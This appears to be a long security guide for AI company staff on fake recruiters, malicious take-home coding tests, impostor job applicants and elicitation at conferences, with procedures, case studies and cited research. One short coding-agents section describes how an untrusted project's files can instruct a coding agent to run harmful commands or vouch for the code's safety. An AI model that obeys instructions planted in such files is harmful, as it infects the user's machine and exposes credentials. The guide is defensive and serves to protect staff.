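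However, investigators have mostly looked for schemes that target officials. Nextgov/FCW's review of prosecutions covered only government personnel. FDD found the Smiao network by searching LinkedIn for jobs in geopolitical risk, which would miss a fake firm advertising for machine-learning engineers. According to the law firm Steptoe, FBI counterintelligence head Roman Rozhavsky has warned that sham consultancies also ask for proprietary company information and that foreign actors often target source code. An AI company has good reason to prepare for this method, but it should not tell staff that spies are known to be using it on AI researchers.

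### Why the usual warning signs fail

OpenAI acknowledges that these approaches are easy to confuse with ordinary hiring. It suggests looking for a verifiable job title, credible details about the employer, reasonable pay and a link to a real posting. It also says that an offer that looks too good to be true probably is.

The usual warning signs of a fake offer, such as unusually high pay, are more useful to a laid-off policy analyst than to an AI researcher. Foresight and Strategy advertised a remote analyst job at upwards of $8,500 a month, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). Many AI researchers would consider that pay low, and the best known of them may get genuine offers worth millions. The US Army warns its personnel about "disproportionate" payments such as $1,000 for a two-page paper, but an honest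 client might well pay an AI expert that much. The genuine founder of an unannounced start-up may also write personally, praise a researcher's work, withhold the company's name and ask her to keep quiet, and there will be no job posting to check.

The British government's app for judging online contacts has the same weakness. It asks whether the sender flattered the user or made a major financial offer, according to Information Age's *New government app launched to detect online spies*. Those questions would also flag many real recruiters who contact AI staff.

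Fake recruiters, like fake video calls, are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose 2,000 employees each receive 50 approaches a year, and 20 of those 100,000 approaches are fake. The table compares judging every approach by its tone with checking the firm only when an employee wants to pursue an offer. All the inputs are assumptions, because no reliable counts exist.

| | Judging every approach by tone | Checking firms before going further |
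|---|---|---|
| Genuine approaches examined | 99,980 | 2,000 |
| Fake approaches examined | 20 | 4 |
| Genuine ones wrongly flagged | 10%, or 9,998 | 1%, or 20 |
| Fake ones correctly flagged | 80%, or 16 | 75%, or 3 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 626 | About 1 in 8 |

Even if fakes were ten times as common, only about one in 63 alarms based on tone would involve a fake. Checking the firms misses the 16 fakes that nobody pursued, but those recruiters learned little. This method takes about one check per employee per year.

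### How to check a firm

Few people will tell their employer that they are considering another job, so an employee should be able to do most of the checking alone. The security team should offer help and promise not to tell her manager.

1. Ask for the firm's full legal name, the recruiter's full name, and the name of the client or employer. A real recruiter may hold back the client's name at first, but the employee should have it before she discusses her work in any detail.
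2. Look up the firm in the official company register of the place where it claims to be. FDD found no record of Foresight and Strategy in the corporate directories it searched. A matching record proves much less. RiverMerge Strategies, one of the Smiao network's fake firms, really was registered in Colorado, about a month after someone registered its web address in Beijing. The employee should compare the address, founding date and line of business too, since one of the sites found in July 2026 gave the registration number of an unrelated London charity.
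3. Make a second-channel check on the recruiter. For a well-known company, that means finding the main number on its official website and asking for the recruiter by name. This also catches an impostor using a real recruiter's identity. For an unknown firm, the number on its own website proves nothing, and one of the July sites listed numbers that regulators reserve for film and television. A former client or a mutual acquaintance whom the employee already knows is better.
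4. Watch for details that change. A "William Harrison" who offered reporters $300 an article claimed to represent a Singapore firm, but his WhatsApp account showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. Payment from a stranger's account is another reason to stop, and the Five Eyes warning says it happens often.

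If none of these checks confirms that the firm is legitimate, the employee should decline. She may lose a real opportunity with a very new company, though a founder who badly wants to hire her can usually find someone she knows to vouch for him.

A LinkedIn profile does not confirm a person's identity. LinkedIn blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, according to the University of Portsmouth's *New ‘Think Before you Link’ App will help businesses and the public* (2022). A video interview doesn't confirm identity either, given the interest in face-swapping software.

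Confirming who the recruiter is changes only some of what the employee may discuss:

| | She may discuss | She should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Before confirmation | Her public profile, and questions about the job | A detailed CV, her colleagues' names, what she has access to |
| After confirmation | Published work, general skills, the pay and role she wants | Unpublished methods and results, code, plans, who can reach the weights |
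| After signing a contract | The same as after confirmation | The same as after confirmation |

Even a genuine recruiter from a rival lab has no right to an employer's secrets. An employee who signs the recruiter's confidentiality agreement is still bound by the one she signed with her employer, and the operators of the seized websites used such agreements to look legitimate. Until she has confirmed that the recruiter is genuine, she should not open files or run code from the recruiter, because some job offers deliver malware.

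### Expert networks and other outside work

Expert networks are firms that charge clients, often investors, for conversations with people who know an industry. Most networks are genuine, but an employee who confirms that one exists may still not know who is asking the questions, because the client may stay anonymous. Networks commonly forbid experts to share confidential information, but the person running the call can't tell which details a particular lab keeps secret.

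An AI company could reasonably adopt these rules:

- Staff who can read model weights or who know unpublished methods do no paid calls or reports about AI for outsiders.
- Other staff get written approval first, for one named client and one topic. If the network won't name the client, the answer is no.
- A new topic or client needs new approval, because the requests in these schemes change gradually.
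- The firm that signed the contract pays, from an account in its own name.
- Someone who knows the field reads any written report before the client does.

The ban will cost some people money, though probably not much compared with their salaries. The company should exempt ordinary peer review and university teaching, and state that the rules do not restrict lawful disclosures to regulators. It should also let employees admit to an earlier undeclared report without automatic punishment, because a recruiter benefits if they are afraid to admit it.

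Former employees are harder to protect because they may need the income and the company can't approve their clients. At the exit interview, the company can remind them what remains confidential, describe the sequence of requests, and give them a contact who will help them check a firm even years later. Steptoe recommends training contractors as well, including those abroad.

### Whether awareness campaigns change behaviour

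The best-known campaign on this subject is Britain's "Think Before You Link". The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) started it, and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, now runs it. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for employers, tells staff to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the potential threat, report the profile to the security manager and remove it from their network.

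CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants within weeks of its launch in April 2021. Visits to its public website rose by 3,630% from a month earlier, and people downloaded its videos over 1,100 times in one day. These figures measure attention to the campaign, but not whether anyone refused a fake recruiter.

A year later, researchers at the University of Portsmouth surveyed 1,000 British professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for work. They found that 51% said they automatically accepted requests to connect. As motives for fake profiles, 80% thought of fraud and 64% thought of economic espionage. These figures don't show that the campaign failed, because the published results include no earlier survey and don't separate people who had seen the campaign from those who hadn't. Button, Shepherd and Jung, in *Economic espionage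 via fake social media profiles in the UK*, surveyed 2,000 professionals, but only about requests to connect. Such requests come long before a paid report, and accepting one gives away little by itself.

NPSA advises employers to record a baseline before the campaign, run it for 12 weeks, then examine reporting statistics and survey staff. That would be a reasonable start, but no published evaluation appears to have measured whether the campaign changed how people respond to recruiters. More reports afterwards could mean that staff had become more alert or that more fake recruiters had contacted them.

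Ofcom's *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance fraud* (2025) describes a randomised online trial with 4,201 British adults, which suggests that a better test is feasible. Several AI companies could jointly give half their staff the checking procedure, show everyone the same set of invented firms, some with a valid company registration, and record who contacts the firm independently before agreeing to write a report. The companies should tell participants that the offers are invented, since a fake job offer could be as cruel as a fake bonus. People will be more careful in an exercise than when they receive a flattering message at home, but the trial would at least show whether they had learned how to check.

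## Handling coding tests and job interviews safely

Some fake recruiters try to get an engineer to run a program that copies the passwords and keys from her computer. Engineers are unusually exposed to this because running a stranger's code is a normal part of applying for a job. In a typical take-home test, the candidate downloads a project, installs whatever it needs, gets it working and fixes a bug. An engineer who followed the usual advice never to run software from strangers could not complete the test.

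Taking a coding test on a work laptop can put the employer at risk. The laptop may hold signed-in browser sessions, keys to cloud servers and credentials for publishing software. Malware can copy these in minutes, even if the engineer signs in with a passkey. According to DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026), a fake test lets attackers get in, run their code and steal credentials in a single interaction. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI staff take tests on work laptops, but Information Age's *Considering that great-sounding new dev job you saw online?* warns that some job seekers may have compromised their current employers this way.

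### The North Korea-linked campaigns

In Operation Dream Job, attackers use fake job offers, often in the defence industry, to get people to open malicious files. Researchers attribute the operation to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. In August 2026 the security company Check Point described a new round of attacks aimed at defence organisations, including some in France and Germany. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the attackers used imitation websites to deliver a PDF viewer containing malware.

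Contagious Interview, which researchers first reported in November 2023, is aimed at software developers. Security companies also call the group behind it DeceptiveDevelopment, Void Dokkaebi or WaterPlum. WeLiveSecurity, the research blog of the security company ESET, and Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describe how an attack unfolds:

1. A recruiter with a fake or hijacked profile contacts a developer on LinkedIn or a freelance site and offers a well-paid job.
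2. The recruiter asks the developer to download a project from a code-sharing site and review or run it as a test.
3. The project starts the malware, often while appearing to work normally.
4. The malware copies saved browser logins, stored passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It then downloads a second program that can record keystrokes and let the attackers control the computer.
5. The attackers may add malicious code to the developer's own projects, which infects colleagues who download them.

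The third step has changed most. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a technique that researchers had discovered the month before. It abuses Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular code editor that can run tasks automatically when someone opens a project. The editor first asks whether the user trusts the project's authors, but a candidate who wants the job will probably click yes. The security company Elastic has also found test projects with malware hidden in image files.

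| Trick | What starts the malware | Can the candidate spot it by reading the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor task | Opening the project in VS Code and trusting it | Usually, in a short settings file |
| Code hidden in a configuration file | Running, building or checking the project | Sometimes, though it may sit far off the right edge of the screen |
| Malware in an image or font file | A task or program in the project that loads the file | Rarely, unless she notices what loads it |
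| Malicious dependency (outside code that the project needs) | Installing or running the dependency | Rarely, because the code is somewhere else |

### Scale and victims

On 18 September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published a joint warning about WaterPlum. The group infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*. It also stole money or credentials from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. Earlier, iTnews' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* reported at least 230 identified victims, and SecurityWeek's *Freelance Software Developers in North Korean Malware Crosshairs* reported hundreds over about a year. The campaign has probably grown, but the figures don't show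 by how much, because the agencies counted devices and the earlier researchers counted the victims they could find.

The agencies traced about $10.7 million to North Korea, or roughly $360 per infected device. That suggests the attackers were trying to steal from many people rather than spy on a few selected researchers. The warning mentions AI companies mainly as firms the attackers pretend to represent. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the attackers "often impersonate" real AI and cryptocurrency firms. None of these accounts names an employee of a leading AI developer as a victim of a fake coding test.

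AI companies still have good reasons to prepare. Trend Micro found that the group also looks for signing keys and access to the systems that build and release software. Greig reports that the attackers kept access to some victims' computers in the hope that another technology firm would hire those victims, so a new employee could bring an infection with her. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*, describes another group, UNK_DeadDrop, that uses similar methods. CERT-EU also relays a report that hackers linked to the Russian group Sandworm posed as recruiters and got IT staff to install a tampered VPN program. A state that wanted an AI company's code could easily copy the technique.

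AI companies can also make themselves harder to impersonate. They could state on their careers pages that they never ask candidates to install software or paste commands, and they could host their own tests on a website where nothing runs on the candidate's computer.

### Fake repairs during video interviews

In another version of Contagious Interview, the candidate fills in a long application form on a fake interview site. The last question asks for a video answer. The site requests access to the camera, then displays an error and a "How to fix" link. The link opens instructions to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, and paste in a line of text that downloads malware. WeLiveSecurity suggests that the long form helps the scam because people who have nearly finished don't want to give up.

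Developers often paste commands from websites, so an instruction to do so looks less strange to them than to an accountant. But a website never needs a terminal command to use a camera, because the browser handles the permission. Staff can learn never to paste a command or install an update to join or repair a call, with no exceptions. The candidate can instead offer to continue by phone or on a meeting link she creates.

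### How one video call reached OpenAI

In March 2026 attackers targeted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, with a fake repair. Axios is a free JavaScript package that helps programs communicate over the web, and other software downloads it nearly 100 million times a week. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Saayman confirmed the attack, which researchers attribute to a North Korean group they call UNC1069.

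About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, apparent staff profiles and channels full of its LinkedIn posts. He then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people, and saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan. In an account reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), he wrote that he installed it because he "presumed it was something to do with teams".

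The attackers used Saayman's credentials to publish two infected versions of Axios on 31 March, the first at 00:21 UTC. Users began reporting the problem at around 01:00, and the attackers used his account to delete the reports. Another Axios contributor noticed the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

During those three hours, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the infected versions. The process had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac apps are genuine. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate. The company replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*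 notes that OpenAI was one of many organisations affected.

No training at OpenAI could have prevented this, because the attackers deceived someone who did not work there. OpenAI blamed its own settings, which let the process follow a movable label instead of one fixed version of a tool and accept new packages immediately. Waiting even a day before installing any new version would have kept out both infected ones. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. It also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quick way to approve exceptions.

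OpenAI began adding such a delay after the Axios attack, but had not finished when another infected package arrived in May. The package infected two employees' computers that did not yet have the new settings, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI does not mention social engineering in this case, but it shows that leaving even a few machines unprotected is a risk.

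An AI company's own engineers may also maintain popular packages, which makes them targets whatever their role at the company. Several other maintainers later reported similar approaches. Pelle Wessman joined a supposed podcast recording and refused to install an app to fix an error. The attackers then asked him to run a terminal command. He refused again, and they deleted the conversation and disappeared. Jean Burellier declined a fake Teams update and suggested another time, and the attackers removed him from their Slack workspaces. Refusing ended each attack, which is encouraging, but people who installed the "fix" are less likely to have come forward.

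Saayman planned to stop publishing with stored credentials, among other changes. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, argued that neither this nor two-factor sign-in matters once malware is on the maintainer's computer. He is right that malware can act as the maintainer, but a release that needed approval from a second person on a different computer would still have been much harder to fake. AI companies should require such approval for any widely used package that their staff publish.

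### A safe way to take a coding test

Trend Micro recommends a disposable virtual machine as the most effective protection. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs in a window or on a rented server, and the user can delete it afterwards. A candidate could use one like this:

1. **Keep the test off company devices.** Create the virtual machine on a personal computer, or rent one through a personal account.
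2. **Keep secrets out of it.** Turn off shared folders and the shared clipboard. Don't sign in to a browser, email or password manager. Use a new code-sharing account that can reach only the test.
3. **Look before running anything.** Read the files on the code-sharing site or in a plain text viewer with long lines wrapped. Check for a file called tasks.json with a task set to run when the folder opens, for scripts that run during installation, and for odd text at the end of configuration files.
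4. **Run the project only inside the virtual machine.** Submit the answer from there too. Never copy the project to another computer or reuse its code, because some of the candidates Elastic describes unknowingly republished infected projects.
5. **Delete the machine** when the test is over.

The virtual machine provides most of the protection. Inspecting the project may expose a clumsy attack but will miss many careful ones. A test run with no suspicious behaviour is weak evidence that the project is safe, because one of the programs Trend Micro analysed avoids running in cloud testing environments. A candidate who sees nothing suspicious should still not move the project to her real computer.

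She will probably take the video interview on a computer or phone that she uses for other things, so she should join in a browser without installing anything.

### The first hour after a mistake

An engineer who has run a suspicious project or command on her real computer should assume that the attackers already have whatever data was on it. She and the security team can still limit what the attackers do with that data.

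1. She disconnects the computer from the network but leaves it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence.
2. She calls the security team from her phone and tells them what she ran, when, and what the computer could reach. She should also call about a personal computer if she has ever used it for work.
3. The security team ends her sessions and replaces every password, key and token the computer held. Nobody does this from the infected machine, where the malware could copy the new ones.
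4. She photographs the recruiter's messages and writes down the project's address before the attackers delete them.
5. The team pauses software releases she could have changed, and looks for new sign-in methods, packages and changes to code.

OpenAI took similar steps in May, isolating the affected systems, ending sessions, replacing credentials and restricting some releases. To find altered code, the team should compare the code with a copy made before the infection. Names and dates aren't reliable evidence, since Trend Micro found that attackers rewrote earlier changes while keeping the original author and time. The infected computer needs a complete reinstallation because removing only the program she noticed may leave others behind.

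### Friction and secret job searches

Setting up a first virtual machine might take an hour, and later ones a few minutes. That is manageable for a take-home test but awkward in a 45-minute live interview. Machine-learning tests may also need a graphics processor, which a virtual machine on a laptop often can't use well, but renting a suitable server for an afternoon usually costs only a few dollars. The candidate can also ask for a test that runs entirely in a browser, on a testing site whose address she has looked up herself.

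Staff who hide a job search are unlikely to ask for a safe machine, so the company could give everyone a ready-made virtual machine and a one-page guide to running untrusted code, without recording who downloads them. Engineers also need the virtual machine to test new models and tools, so using it doesn't reveal a job search.

A company can sensibly forbid coding tests on its laptops, but punishing an engineer who reports having taken one is dangerous, because fear of punishment may lead her to spend the first hour deciding whether to call. The security team should promise in writing not to tell her manager, and should extend that promise to the staff who monitor insider risk, who might otherwise treat a planned departure as a reason to watch her. The promise can't cover deliberate theft. Some people will still keep quiet, so the company should also let only managed laptops reach code and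 model weights, which leaves an attacker much less to gain from infecting a home computer.

### Coding agents

Many candidates now hand their test to a coding agent, an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands. An agent told to "get this project working" will probably install the dependencies, build the project and run its tests. Any of those steps can start the malware, which then has the same access as the agent. Trend Micro found malicious code that starts whenever ordinary build or code-checking tools run. It does not discuss agents running test projects, but the code would start whether a person or an agent ran the tool.

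Coding agents add their own risks. A candidate who has turned off approval requests to save time may never see the command that infects her computer. Some agents also read instructions and settings from the project, so an attacker can use these to direct the agent to run something harmful or assure it that the code is safe.

The agent should therefore run inside the disposable virtual machine with the project. Malware could steal the agent's key too, so the candidate should use a personal account or key with a low spending limit. The agent should have no connection to her email, files or employer. She should not use her company's agent account, which may have access to internal code.

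An AI agent that can read files but not run commands is useful for inspecting the project. The candidate could ask it to list everything that would run when someone opens, installs or builds the project, and to flag long lines and unreadable code. This is quicker than reading hundreds of files herself, and the agent may notice things she would miss. It may also be wrong, so she should stay in the virtual machine even if it finds nothing suspicious.

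### Applicants under false identities

Job applicants can also deceive employers. In its share-offering filing, Anthropic warned investors about applicants using false identities, but the passage Constantin quotes does not identify them or indicate whether the company hired any.

North Korea's remote IT workers are the best-documented example. They mainly aim to earn salaries for the government, but some have stolen data or extorted employers. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports that these workers can apply for jobs with identity documents stolen from victims of fake coding tests.

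Exabeam, a security software company, hired one such applicant. In TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*, Exabeam's research head says that the man passed a technical interview, a take-home test, a video interview and a background check. His driving licence was forged, and interviewers suspected that an AI tool was feeding him answers. Exabeam caught him when he first signed in, because his username matched one in a database of known North Korean activity. Exabeam sells monitoring software, so it benefits from telling this story, but it also admits that its own hiring checks failed.

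Interviewers and recruiters can do several things:

- Meet the candidate in person before granting access, and compare the face with the identity document and the interview recordings, if the candidate agreed to recording. One meeting is not enough by itself, because the workers sometimes send stand-ins, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026).
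- Ask casual questions about the candidate's town or university, as the FBI recommends, and change a technical problem halfway through to see whether the candidate can adapt.
- Make a second-channel check on every reference.
- Hand over the laptop in person. Accomplices sometimes keep dozens of company laptops at one address so that workers abroad can control them remotely.
- Limit new employees' access for the first few weeks, and watch their accounts more closely.

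These checks should apply to every candidate for a given role. Official lists of warning signs include awkward English, a poor connection and reluctance to turn on the camera, but many honest applicants show these signs too. An in-person identity check is fairer than relying on an interviewer's suspicion, and it is harder for an impostor to pass.

Interviewers should also open an applicant's code only in a disposable virtual machine, because a candidate's sample project can carry the same malware as a recruiter's test.

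## Keeping technical secrets in conversation at conferences and social events

An attacker who wants an idea instead of a password may be able to get it by talking to a researcher over a drink, without malware, a fake firm or payment. This technique, called elicitation, also works online. DCSA's *BTAC Bulletin* (2025), from the US agency that oversees security at defence contractors, describes adversaries who build trust in gaming forums and gradually draw out details of people's work.

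No published account appears to describe an AI company losing a secret through conversation at a conference or social event. This is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, since the person who revealed the secret may never realise they did.

### How a stranger gets answers without asking questions

An FBI brochure (2015) lists 21 elicitation techniques, most of which exploit good manners or professional pride. Someone could easily use five of them in one short conversation.

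Dana is at a conference reception when Paul, who says he works at a start-up, tells her that her talk was the best of the day and that she was obviously the person who got the model to train so smoothly. She says two colleagues did most of that work, and names them. Paul confides that his start-up wasted four months on a form of attention that uses less compute, and Dana admits that her team gave up on it too. When he says that training on AI-written text always ruins a model, she tells him it doesn't if the text is filtered properly. He guesses that her last training run took between two and six months, and she says it took about three. Finally, he talks about her company's new data centre as though he had friends there and says it must have been painful to give every chip to a single run, and she agrees that it was.

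Paul has not asked any questions, but he now knows of two more people to approach and a method not worth trying, and he has a hint about preparing data and two facts about a training run.

| Technique | Why it works | A reply that reveals little |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | People like to feel appreciated | "Thanks. The paper has the details we can share." |
| Traded confidence | People feel they owe something in return | "That sounds frustrating. What did you do next?" |
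| Deliberate error | Experts like to correct mistakes | "I've heard people argue both sides." |
| Range offered for confirmation | One small number seems harmless | "We don't discuss our training runs." |
| Feigned knowledge | There seems no point in hiding what he knows | "I don't talk about our data centres." |

Paul may also be who he says he is. Honest researchers flatter each other, complain about failed projects and guess wrong too. The US Navy's investigative service, NCIS, asks in a leaflet how to tell a social conversation from one with a hidden purpose, and answers, "You don't know, really." So Dana needs a way to protect her company's secrets that doesn't depend on working out who Paul is.

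### How harmless facts add up

Dana's answers seem worth little separately. But suppose that Paul, or someone working with him, puts together four pieces of information:

- A newspaper has reported that the data centre holds 50,000 chips.
- The manufacturer's website gives each chip's top speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- An engineer at another table has grumbled that the chips average only 40% of that speed.
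- Dana has said that the run took about three months, or 90 days, and used every chip.

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A rival could use a model's training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it, to estimate what the model cost and to judge how much of its quality came from scale and how much from better methods. If better methods seem to explain most of it, the rival knows they are worth stealing.

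Some of the four pieces are more valuable than others. An expert might guess that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their top speed, which would put the total between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10²⁶. If Paul knew only that the run took between one and six months, his estimate would range from 0.5 to 3.1 × 10²⁶. Dana's answer therefore narrowed the estimate far more than the engineer's did. A company can do this calculation before a conference to find the one or two numbers that most need protecting. Staff are more likely to remember those than a rule that every detail is secret.

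### What the Scharff experiments found

Psychologists have repeatedly tested one style of elicitation, named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War. *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) describes its five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, doesn't press for information, begins by recounting what he already knows, makes claims for the other person to confirm or deny, and treats anything new as already known or unimportant.

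In a typical experiment, volunteers learn the details of an invented terrorist plot. They then play an informant who needs help from the police but sympathises with the plotters, so they have to reveal some information but not too much. The interviewer uses either Scharff's tactics or direct questions.

Oleszkiewicz's thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), reports three experiments with a total of 379 volunteers. In each, Scharff's tactics drew out more new information than direct questions did, although in one experiment this was true only when the interviewer's claims were correct. Volunteers interviewed with Scharff's tactics thought they had revealed less than they had, while those asked direct questions thought they had revealed more. The tactics had the greatest advantage with less cooperative volunteers, so employees' natural reserve may not be enough to protect a company's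 secrets.

Professionals can learn the technique. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of a group of 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants. The trained officers seemed less eager for information than the untrained ones but obtained more of it.

The gain in information is not entirely reliable, however. In a similar exercise, 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers each interviewed two volunteers, who together knew 30 facts that the officer didn't. Officers trained in the technique obtained an average of 9.8 of these facts and untrained officers 8.3, a difference that chance could explain. Volunteers who spoke to untrained officers thought they had each given away an average of 7.3 new facts, but the true average was 4.2. Those who spoke to trained officers were about right, estimating 5.4 when the true average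 was 4.9.

*Eliciting information from small cells of sources* also found no difference in the amount of information obtained. But volunteers interviewed with Scharff's tactics underestimated how much they had revealed and overestimated how much other members of their group had revealed. An employee who makes the same mistake at a conference may speak freely because she believes her colleagues have already told the stranger more.

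May and Granhag compared an interviewer who announced that he already knew most of the important information with one who simply started reciting what he knew. Volunteers thought the second interviewer knew more, and they made less effort to work out what he didn't know. Paul's casual mention of the data centre therefore probably works better than a boast about his contacts would.

The evidence for deliberate errors is weaker. In one of Oleszkiewicz's experiments, correct claims drew out more information than a mix of correct and false ones. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* found that correct claims also hid the interviewer's aims better. But the volunteers were discussing an invented plot, in which they had no professional pride, so deliberate errors could still work well on experts.

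### From role-play to a conference

The volunteers knew they were in an interview with someone who wanted information. They had to reveal something to get help, and they had only just learned the facts they were protecting. Dana owes Paul nothing and can walk away, which should make her safer. But she doesn't know she is being interviewed, and she has spent two years on work she loves to discuss. Nobody can say which of these differences matters more, so we can't use the experiments to predict how much a researcher would reveal at a reception.

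They do give good reason to distrust an employee's impression that she told a stranger nothing important. People misjudged what they had revealed even when they knew they were supposed to be careful and were asked about it soon afterwards. Dana, who was enjoying the party, would have had less reason to keep track of what she said.

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) tested whether a warning helps. They told half of their 120 volunteers to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. The advice made no difference. Volunteers who received it revealed an average of 1.62 facts that the interviewer already knew, compared with 1.65 for those who did not.

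The advice may have failed because it was so brief, and the researchers recommend testing fuller training. The advice also has a basic weakness, because the volunteer has to guess what the interviewer knows and Scharff's tactics distort that guess. Dana would do better to consider what her company has published, because Paul can't change that by pretending to know more.

### Preparing for an event

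DCSA advises defence contractors to brief staff on threats specific to the event, review all presentation material and tell staff not to post about their travel. An older security brief from the FBI (2011) recommends preparing talking points in advance and not getting into such conversations alone. An AI company could turn this into a procedure that takes each person about an hour:

1. **Write down what is public.** Dana lists the published facts about her work, with the paper or announcement where each appeared. Someone who approves publications checks the list and adds anything else she may discuss. They also talk through the subjects to avoid, such as failed methods, chip numbers and release dates. She takes only the public list with her, because a list of secrets would be a gift to a thief.
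2. **Practise two or three deflections aloud.** A colleague plays Paul for ten minutes and keeps trying after the first refusal. Dana might practise pointing to the paper, asking a question in return and saying plainly that she can't discuss something.
3. **Agree on a colleague to check with.** If Dana isn't sure whether something is public, she can say that she will find out and send the person a link later. Her colleague can also join a conversation that has become difficult. They should not discuss the answer in the hotel lobby, which is no more private than the café tables where D'iu allegedly photographed laptop screens.
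4. **Make notes the same evening.** Dana writes down whom she met, which subjects they kept returning to and whether she said anything that wasn't on the list. The notes should name the subject ("length of the run") without repeating the secret. If something slipped out, she tells the security team.

Somebody should then compare the notes of everyone who attended. Dana and the engineer may each remember one pleasant conversation, and only someone who read both sets of notes would see that Paul was collecting the parts of a calculation.

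Deflections have to be consistent. Suppose Dana says "no" when Paul guesses wrong about her work and "I can't discuss that" when he guesses right. Paul can then treat each refusal as a yes. She should refuse to discuss the whole subject, including guesses she could safely deny. The FBI and NCIS also suggest pretending not to know, but that is a poor choice for a researcher whose name is on the paper. Other researchers will not believe her, and most already accept that people at companies can't discuss everything.

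### Rehearsal compared with slides

The closest thing to a trial of this kind of practice is *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024), a study of 72 employees at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. All the participants read slides about elicitation. Half then spent about five weeks receiving practice messages, some suspicious and some harmless, with feedback on which ones they should have reported. Over the next year, when the participants thought the study had ended, the researchers sent both groups more messages.

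| | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation messages reported | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmless networking messages wrongly reported | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Elicitation messages answered | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The difference in answers could be due to chance, but the difference in reporting was large and lasted. In the final test, after a year, 42.9% of the practice group reported the message, compared with 17.6% of the other group. The benefits of phishing training have usually faded much sooner.

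It is less clear that practice made people better at telling the two kinds of message apart. The usual measure of this is

*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F),

where H is the share of elicitation messages that people reported, F is the share of harmless ones, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The group averages in the table give a *d*′ of 0.89 for slides and 0.96 for practice, which is hardly any difference. Caputo and colleagues calculated a score for each person and found a wider gap, 1.02 against 1.39. But they first multiplied each rate by that message type's share of all the messages, which the standard formula doesn't do. Practice may mostly have made people readier to report anything unusual.

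The trial used only emails and text messages, so it can't show whether rehearsal helps someone keep a secret face to face. One result suggests that people should practise in the setting where they will need the skill. Nobody in the slides group reported a suspicious text message, while 25% of the practice group did, and most of those who did had practised on a text message. Ten minutes of spoken rehearsal takes so little time that this evidence is enough to justify it. A company that wants better evidence could give staff invented secrets, hold a mock reception with colleagues playing strangers, and count how many secrets the rehearsed and unrehearsed groups gave away.

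### What caution costs

Researchers go to conferences partly to hear about unpublished work, and people share it partly because they get something in return. A lab whose staff only listen will probably hear less each year. SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a guide for academic researchers, lists subtle questioning, professional requests and flattery as warning signs, but a good conversation at a poster session may well include all three.

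This is why the reported advice to avoid strangers at industry events is poor. Staff who find one rule absurd may also take the sensible ones less seriously. NCIS warns even people with military secrets not to become so wary that they avoid making contacts and friends. Asking staff to report everyone who seems suspicious would also lead to false reports. If the practice group's error rate applied at a conference, a researcher who met 40 honest strangers would report eight of them.

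Those mistakes would affect some nationalities more than others. The warning signs that MITRE taught include poor English and any link to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. DCSA's advice on conferences is for events "where foreign nationals are present", which describes every major AI conference. Chinese researchers do much of the field's best work, and a company that treats them as suspects will lose collaborators and job candidates, and insult its own Chinese staff. Nationality is also a poor guide to the threat. According to Prokerala, the New York Times found that threats came from Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as from China and Russia. A competitor can easily send someone with Dana's accent who went to her university.

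The newspaper also reported that some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. They presumably feared romantic approaches, but married people and women can give away a training method just as easily. Such a policy would also deny people career opportunities because of their sex and marital status, which is illegal in many places.

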